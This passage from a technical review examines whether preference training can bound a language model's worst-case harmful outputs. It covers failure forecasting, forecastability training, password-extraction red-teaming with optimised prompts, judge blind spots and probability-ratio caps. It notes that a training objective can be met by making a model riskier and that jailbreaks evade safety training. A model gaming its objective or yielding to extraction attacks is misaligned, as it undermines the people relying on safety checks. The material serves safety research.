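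Forecasts on real prompts have been both too low and too high. Schwarzer and Niekum used tests of 44 prompts to forecast the probability that a model's answer to a toxic user prompt would open with an offensive word. They studied eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true worst-query risk was 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend as models got larger. In another experiment with a similar measure and one small model, the average forecast was too low with a test of 1,000 prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. An operator therefore can't assume that the forecast won't understate the risk.

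### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast works better. Their method repeatedly splits a pool of prompts into a small test set and a larger simulated deployment set. It fits the usual line to the ten highest test scores, forecasts the highest deployment scores and penalises the squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forecast}} = \sum_{j} w_j \big(\hat\psi_j - \psi_j\big)^2.$$

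Here $\psi_j$ is the $j$-th highest score in the deployment set and $\hat\psi_j$ is the forecast for that rank. The sum covers only ranks too extreme for the test to measure directly, and $w_j$ weights each order of magnitude of deployment size equally. Both the forecast and the actual scores depend on the model's parameters, so gradient descent can reduce this "forecastability loss" directly.

Training could also make a model more predictable by making it worse. If the forecast of a prompt's risk is too high, raising the risk makes the forecast accurate. This happened in one trial, where the forecast error fell by a factor of nine while the worst prompt's typical chance of causing a failure rose from about 11% to 55%. The method therefore blocks any part of the gradient that would raise a prompt's risk, and a further term keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

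In the first of the two main experiments, a password game, the small open model Qwen3-0.6B received a one-token password and an instruction never to reveal it. Most prompts used ordinary tricks to extract the password. A few contained text that a search algorithm had optimised against the model, at a rate chosen so that a test would almost never include one and a deployment almost always would. Training reduced the mean squared error from 3.08 to 0.07 squared orders of magnitude, which means the typical error fell from a factor of 57 to a factor of 1.8.

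The worst prompt's chance of success also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. Ordinary fine-tuning against leaks achieved the same reduction but improved the forecasts less and changed the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts far more.

The second experiment used a program that moves through a small grid to a goal while avoiding traps. The risk score was the expected shortfall from the best possible result. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps, so a deployment contained three such layouts on average and a test usually contained none. Forecastability training reduced the squared error of the forecasts 14-fold, compared with 15-fold for training directly against risk. It did better than direct training only after a further statistical correction to the forecasts, when the reductions were 52-fold and 26-fold, respectively. Forecastability training also reduced the worst shortfall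 by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for direct training.

Results on real user prompts were weaker. An early set of runs seemed to reduce the forecast error sharply, but the trained models had stopped giving usable replies. The researchers found that most of the replies they checked consisted of asterisks, and they do not count those runs as evidence. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of about three and left 79 of 80 ordinary replies normal. All of these experiments scored single tokens or moves on a grid, so they do not show whether the method works for harmful advice that can take many forms.

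### Why an accurate forecast is not a guarantee

The worst query's risk can exceed even a perfect forecast of $Q(n)$. By definition, each prompt has a one-in-$n$ chance of reaching or exceeding $Q(n)$, so among $n$ prompts there is a 63% chance that at least one does. To be 95% sure that no prompt will reach a given level, an operator needs to choose the level that only about one prompt in $20n$ reaches. For a million prompts in the worked example, that level is 1.8%, about six times the forecast of 0.29% (1 in 340).

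The 95% also depends on the line continuing beyond the test. If it bends or jumps there, only prompts riskier than those in the test could reveal this, and a test that included such prompts would not need the extrapolation. Accurate past forecasts make the assumption more plausible, but they can't rule out a failure mode that occurs once in ten million prompts.

A worst-case output guarantee covers even a prompt that somebody chooses because it makes the model fail, while the forecast covers only prompts drawn at random. The forecast chance of failure can be one in a billion for the riskiest of a million random prompts even if a known prompt outside the test makes the model fail every time.

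## Whether any preference objective could bound individual outputs

In theory, a preference objective can forbid every harmful output, often with almost no loss in expected reward. But training a model on that objective gives no worst-case guarantee about its outputs without further assumptions about the optimiser, the prompts, the judge and the initial model.

### The optimum when harmful outputs are forbidden

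Take one prompt, and let $S$ be the set of safe outputs, which is everything outside the harmful set $F$. Keep the RLHF objective, but require $\pi(F) = 0$. The rearrangement that gave the unconstrained optimum still works when every sum runs over $S$ alone:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z_S - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_S), \qquad \pi^*_S(y) = \frac{1}{Z_S}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} \ \text{ for } y \in S,$$

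with $Z_S = \sum_{y \in S} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and $\pi^*_S(y) = 0$ for harmful $y$. The best safe model is the ordinary optimum with the harmful outputs deleted and the rest scaled up to total 1.

The ban lowers the objective by $\beta \log Z - \beta \log Z_S$, which equals $-\beta \log(1 - P^*(F))$, where $P^*(F)$ is the harm probability of the unconstrained optimum. In the earlier example, where a scoring mistake raised that probability to 18% at $\beta = 0.1$, forbidding all harmful outputs would lower the objective by only 0.02 reward points.

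If the reward is the same for every output, the optimum is the reference model conditioned on safety. Its KL divergence from the reference model is $-\log \omega$, where $\omega$ is the reference model's probability of a safe output.

| Safe probability of the reference model, $\omega$ | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 |

Banning unsafe outputs adds only a small KL penalty on prompts where the reference model is already mostly safe, but a large one on prompts where a jailbreak works. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a more general version of this result. For any penalty of the form $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) f(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, the closest distribution confined to a chosen set is the reference model restricted to that set and renormalized. When $f(0) = 0$, the penalty is $\omega f(1/\omega)$, where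 $\omega$ is the probability the reference model assigns to the set. For KL, this is again $-\log \omega$.

A penalty based on the Pearson, or chi-squared, divergence can give some outputs exactly zero probability without any ban on them, as Latham and Moharrami (2026) note in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*. With $f(t) = \frac{1}{2}(t-1)^2$, the best ratio of $\pi(y)$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is $\max(0,\, 1 + (r(y) - \nu)/\beta)$, where the constant $\nu$ makes the probabilities total 1. Any output whose reward is at least $\beta$ below $\nu$ gets probability zero. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a KL term to make the DPO derivation work with this penalty, but the added term removes the exact zeros.

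A worst-case output guarantee requires only a low harm probability, so a finite penalty is enough. Suppose the objective subtracts $M$ points from every harmful output, and all other differences in reward are at most $R$ points. Then

$$\text{odds of harm} \le \text{reference odds} \times e^{(R-M)/\beta}.$$

With $R = 5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a penalty of about 13 points lowers the probability of a harmful output on a prompt from 1% to one in a billion. A penalty of 23 points would bring it at least that low on every prompt where the reference model is safe at least once in a million draws. A softmax model could match this optimum, since the optimum gives every output a nonzero probability.

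An objective can also score several samples together. Matrenok and colleagues showed that when training rewards the best of $k$ samples, the optimum is still the reference model multiplied by an exponential. The same method works for an objective that pays one point only if all $k$ samples are harmless. The optimal odds of harm are then the reference odds times $e^{-k(1-p)^{k-1}/\beta}$, where $p$ is the optimal probability that a sample is harmful. With $k = 10$, $\beta = 0.5$ and a 1% probability of harm before training, $p$ is about 2 in 100 billion.

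### Pointwise constraints in text generation

Researchers in controlled text generation studied such bans before preference training became common. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, call a requirement on every output a pointwise constraint. They write it as the average $\mathbb{E}[\phi] = 1$, where $\phi(y)$ is 1 if $y$ meets the requirement and 0 otherwise. The average equals 1 only if every possible output meets the requirement. RePO similarly requires the average positive cost to be zero.

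Their theorem covers texts up to a fixed length and a base model $a$ that gives all of them positive probability. If the constraints can be satisfied, exactly one distribution that satisfies them has the lowest KL divergence from $a$. For pointwise constraints, it is $p(y) \propto a(y)\,b(y)$, where $b(y)$ is 1 if $y$ meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. They also note that maximising $\mathbb{E}[\phi]$ with a KL penalty, as RLHF would, does not produce this distribution for any $\beta$ above zero.

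Khalifa and colleagues then trained GPT-2 to approximate the ideal distribution under 17 different constraints, such as including a certain word or sounding positive. After 30,000 steps, average compliance was still rising but had not reached 100%. In another experiment, they required every generated biography to be about one profession and half to be about women. The share of biographies about the required profession rose from 17.5% to 92.9% for sports, and from 1.2% to 74.7% for science.

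To see whether their algorithm was at fault, they tried ordinary supervised training. They drew a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuned the model on most of these. When the model best predicted the held-out examples, only 56% of its own texts contained the word. That share rose further only as the model began to memorise its training data.

These constraints were harder than a safety rule in one respect: the base model rarely met them, while a reference model that is already 99% safe starts much closer to its target. But the experiments show that a model trained only on compliant examples can break a simple, perfectly defined rule almost half the time.

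### What training alone can achieve

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) start from the same ideal distribution in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* and call it the gold model $g$. They too observe that fine-tuning, including PPO and DPO, never reduces a text's probability to zero.

The paper's main theorem concerns autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, and polynomial-time computations, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the text's length. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, there are a polynomial-time autoregressive model $a$ and a polynomial-time rule $b$ for which no polynomial-time autoregressive model has the same distribution as $g$. In the stronger version in the appendix, no such model has even the same support.

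Each text in the proof is a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution. The rule accepts a text if the solution is correct, which is quick to check. A model with the same support as $g$ would give a puzzle positive probability exactly when it has a solution. Computing that probability would therefore be a quick way to decide whether any such puzzle is solvable, and no quick way exists if P ≠ NP.

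One can see the difficulty in the formula for the gold model's next token. Let $V(y_{\le j})$ be the probability that the base model, continuing from the first $j$ tokens, ends with an acceptable text. Then

$$g(y_j \mid y_{<j}) = a(y_j \mid y_{<j}) \times \frac{V(y_{\le j})}{V(y_{<j})}.$$

Suppose the base model gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%, and half of A's continuations turn out badly but none of B's do. The gold model gives A only 43%. To compute $V$ exactly, a model must account for every possible continuation.

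The theorem proves that some model and some rule are hard, but it does not prove this for a rule about harm, so it does not show that training cannot make a model safe. It also concerns only exact equality with $g$. Kim and colleagues point out that a model that always writes the same acceptable text satisfies any constraint, so the difficulty is obeying the rule while otherwise preserving the original model. For a plain softmax model, the conclusion about support needs no unproven conjecture because the support includes every finite text, so the proof adds something only for models that can also give tokens zero probability.

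Their own method, GUARD, trains a model $a'$ to approximate $g$, samples from it and discards texts until one passes the rule. If $g'$ is the resulting distribution and $A$ is the share of samples that pass, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, a') = \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, g') - \log A.$$

Better training therefore lowers an upper limit on both the distortion and the number of discarded samples. When the rule was that a 30-token text must contain "amazing", training Gemma-2B raised the share of outputs that passed from 0.23% to 41.6%. When GPT-2 had to give a sad story a happy ending, training raised the share from 0.5% to 30.6%. Training thus cut the average number of samples needed for each accepted output by factors of about 180 and 60. More than half of the trained models' outputs still broke the rule, so the filter was still needed to keep them from the user.

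### Truncating the softmax

Top-k and top-p sampling do not remove harmful texts made of likely tokens, and can make them more likely. Top-p sampling at 0.9 divides the probability of each token it keeps by the total probability of all the tokens it keeps, which is at least 0.9. A 20-token text made only of kept tokens can therefore become up to about 8 times as likely, and a 100-token text up to about 38,000 times as likely.

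Truncation blocks harmful answers that depend on an improbable opening. This helps models whose safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. But an attacker can look for a prompt that makes that opening more likely, and Nazeri and colleagues found harmful continuations even when decoders kept only the 10 or 20 most likely tokens.

Deleting specific words works only for rules about words, and most harmful advice contains no single token that a decoder could delete. Kim and colleagues describe a decoder that removes one forbidden token at every step. It never writes the token, but its texts differ from those of $g$. To avoid the word "malaria", for example, $g$ would make sentences about mosquitoes and disease risk less likely from the start, while the decoder would write the same opening as it would without the rule and choose a different word only when "malaria" would have come next.

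### Prompts outside the training set

An objective averaged over training prompts has the same value for a model that is safe on every prompt and for one that is safe only on the training prompts. This is true for any reward, penalty or constraint that depends only on what the model does on those prompts.

No existing theorem goes beyond this limit. RePO's requirement applies only to the training prompts. Even for those prompts, Peng and colleagues call finding a model that meets it "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)", because this would mean searching an enormous space of responses under a cost function with no explicit formula.

 

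Latham and Moharrami prove limits on how far a constrained model can violate its constraint after training on finite data, but they state that their guarantee applies only to an average over a known set of prompts. It does not extend to individual prompts or responses, or to changes in the set of prompts.

Testing the model on fresh random prompts does not close this gap, because attackers do not choose prompts at random. VALID avoids the problem because its guide model never receives the prompt, but a trained assistant must.

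### Harm that the judge misses

The ideal optimum assumes that someone can identify the outputs in $F$. Comparisons alone cannot identify them, because they do not fix the absolute level of the reward. An objective that forbids outputs therefore needs separate labels or a fixed threshold, so it is not based on preferences alone.

In practice the labels come from a judge. Every harmful output is either flagged or missed, so for any model and prompt

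$$P(\text{harmful}) \le P(\text{flagged}) + P(\text{harmful and not flagged}).$$

Training can drive the first term on the right towards zero, but the training signal contains no information about the second. Suppose 1% of the reference model's outputs are harmful, and the judge misses 5% of harmful outputs and never flags a safe one. Conditioning on the judge's approval lowers the probability of harm to about 0.05%, and a stricter ban on flagged outputs cannot lower it further.

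The reward can then raise the harm probability again. If the missed outputs score one point above the safe ones, the optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies their odds by $e^2$, which raises the harm probability to 0.37%. The relevant miss rate is the judge's rate on the trained model's outputs, which may be higher than its rate on an older test set. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in GUARD, which can return undesirable text when its filter fails to recognise it.

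### Violations too rare to affect training

Suppose a training run learns about harm only from a judge's labels on sampled outputs. Relabelling a few unsampled texts as harmful would not change the resulting model. So no algorithm of this kind can rule out harmful outputs so rare that its sampling budget is unlikely to turn them up.

A run of 10 million samples spread evenly over 100,000 prompts provides 100 samples per prompt. If all 100 samples for a prompt are harmless, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3% on the rate of harmful outputs for that prompt, at about 95% confidence. This assumes that the model did not change while the samples accumulated.

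Getting close to the optimum is not enough either. A model's objective value falls short of the maximum by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the optimum has a harm probability of one in a billion on some prompt. A model whose objective value is only 0.001 points lower may have a harm probability of 1.8 in 10,000, which is 180,000 times as high. To keep the harm probability below one in 100 million, training would have to bring the objective value on that prompt within 7 billionths of a point of the maximum.

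### A penalty on the largest probability ratio

The best candidate for a repair replaces the average log-ratio with the largest one. Let $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ be a model that rarely produces harm, and consider

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \max_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

If a model gives each possible response to a prompt at most $C$ times the probability that a safe model gives it, then its probability of a harmful response to that prompt is at most $C$ times the safe model's. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proves this bound for any event. The paper's goal is to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, and its safe model is one that never trained on the text in question.

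They also prove what the average log-ratio gives. Suppose the average is $k$ bits, and the log-ratio of a sampled output stays within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that average except with probability $\delta$. Then for any event $E$,

$$\pi(E \mid x) \le 2^{(1+\varepsilon)k}\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(E \mid x) + \delta.$$

Because of the added $\delta$, the KL penalty can still allow a large increase in the probability of an individual text. If training makes a very improbable text much more likely, that text's log-ratio is far from the average, so $\delta$ must be at least the text's new probability.

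The difference is large even when the measures give similar values. In the table below, the safe model has a one-in-a-billion probability of harm, and the trained model differs from it by 0.69 nats by each measure.

| Measure of the difference | Highest possible harm probability |
|---|---|
| Average log-ratio (KL) | 4.2% |
| Logarithm of the average ratio (Rényi divergence of order 2) | 3 in 100,000 |
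| Largest log-ratio (Rényi divergence of infinite order) | 2 in a billion |

A cap on the ratio doesn't necessarily make the model useless. For a fixed $C$, the model with the highest expected reward produces only the best-scoring $1/C$ of the safe model's outputs, each with $C$ times its original probability. With $C = 100$, it produces only outputs that the reward model ranks in the top 1%. Even if the reward model wrongly ranks every harmful output at the top, the probability of harm is at most 100 times the safe model's.

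Training cannot measure the largest ratio, because the largest value in a sample is only a lower limit on the true maximum. If the trained model gives some text a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the safe model gives it $10^{-14}$, the ratio is $10^8$, but 100,000 samples will probably not include the text. The penalty would then add nothing to the gradient. Training would also have to find such text for every prompt.

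Methods that enforce such a cap control how outputs are drawn or combined. Emde and colleagues reject samples, aiming to limit the largest ratio to an ideal generator that never writes forbidden text. Vyas and colleagues combine models trained on separate parts of the data into a new model. Another method draws $n$ answers from the safe model and returns the one with the highest reward. It can return a text only if one of the draws produced it, so the text's probability is at most $n$ times its probability under the safe model, however bad the reward model is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a general bound that approaches the logarithm of this cap, $\log n$, as the order of the divergence grows. If a developer then trains a network to imitate the selected answers, the cap no longer holds, because imitation again minimises an average.

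*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy even an exact cap and still enable verbatim copying, and notes that the cap guarantees nothing across many prompts. Vyas and colleagues give the simplest difficult case, a prompt that contains the protected text and asks for a copy. The safe model also produces the copy, so the cap allows it. Similarly, a cap on harm allows harmful outputs if a jailbreak also works on the safe model.

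### Assumptions that would close the gaps

Each gap would become a theorem under a suitable assumption.

| Gap | Assumption | Resulting limit on harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| Training stops short of the optimum | On each prompt, the shortfall is at most $\beta\kappa$ | The largest $p$ for which the KL divergence between harm probabilities $p$ and $P^*(F)$ is at most $\kappa$ |
| The judge misses some harm | On each prompt, missed harmful outputs have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$ | The flagged share plus $\varepsilon$ |
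| Violations are too rare to sample | A substitute model writes every harmful output at least $w$ times as often as the trained model | $3/(wn)$ after $n$ harmless samples from the substitute, with 95% confidence |
| New prompts may behave differently | On every prompt, the largest ratio to a safe model is at most $C$ | $C$ times the safe model's harm probability |

The assumption about the substitute would make rare harm testable. If $w = 10{,}000$, then 300,000 harmless samples would bound the probability of harm at one in a billion. But the assumption has to hold for every kind of harmful output, including those that nobody has thought of.

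Restricting the form of the network can make it possible to bound the largest ratio without searching for it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) considers linear softmax models, in which the score of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features. For two such models with weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$, the ratio of their probabilities is at most $\exp(2\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert)$ for every prompt and answer. A developer can compute this bound from the weights without sampling.

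Large language models do not have fixed features, but a similar argument works for any network if training can shift each token's score by at most $b$ from the safe model's. The ratio is then at most $e^{2b}$ for one token and $e^{2bm}$ for a text of $m$ tokens. Keeping the ratio below about 20 for answers of 300 tokens requires $b$ to be at most about 0.005. Training could then change each token's probability by only about 1%, which is probably too little to teach the model much.

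Even with this restriction, any bound on harm would depend on how safe the model was before preference training. If somebody had shown by other means that the starting model's probability of harm was at most 1 in 10 billion on every prompt, including jailbreaks, training under the cap could raise it to at most 20 in 10 billion.
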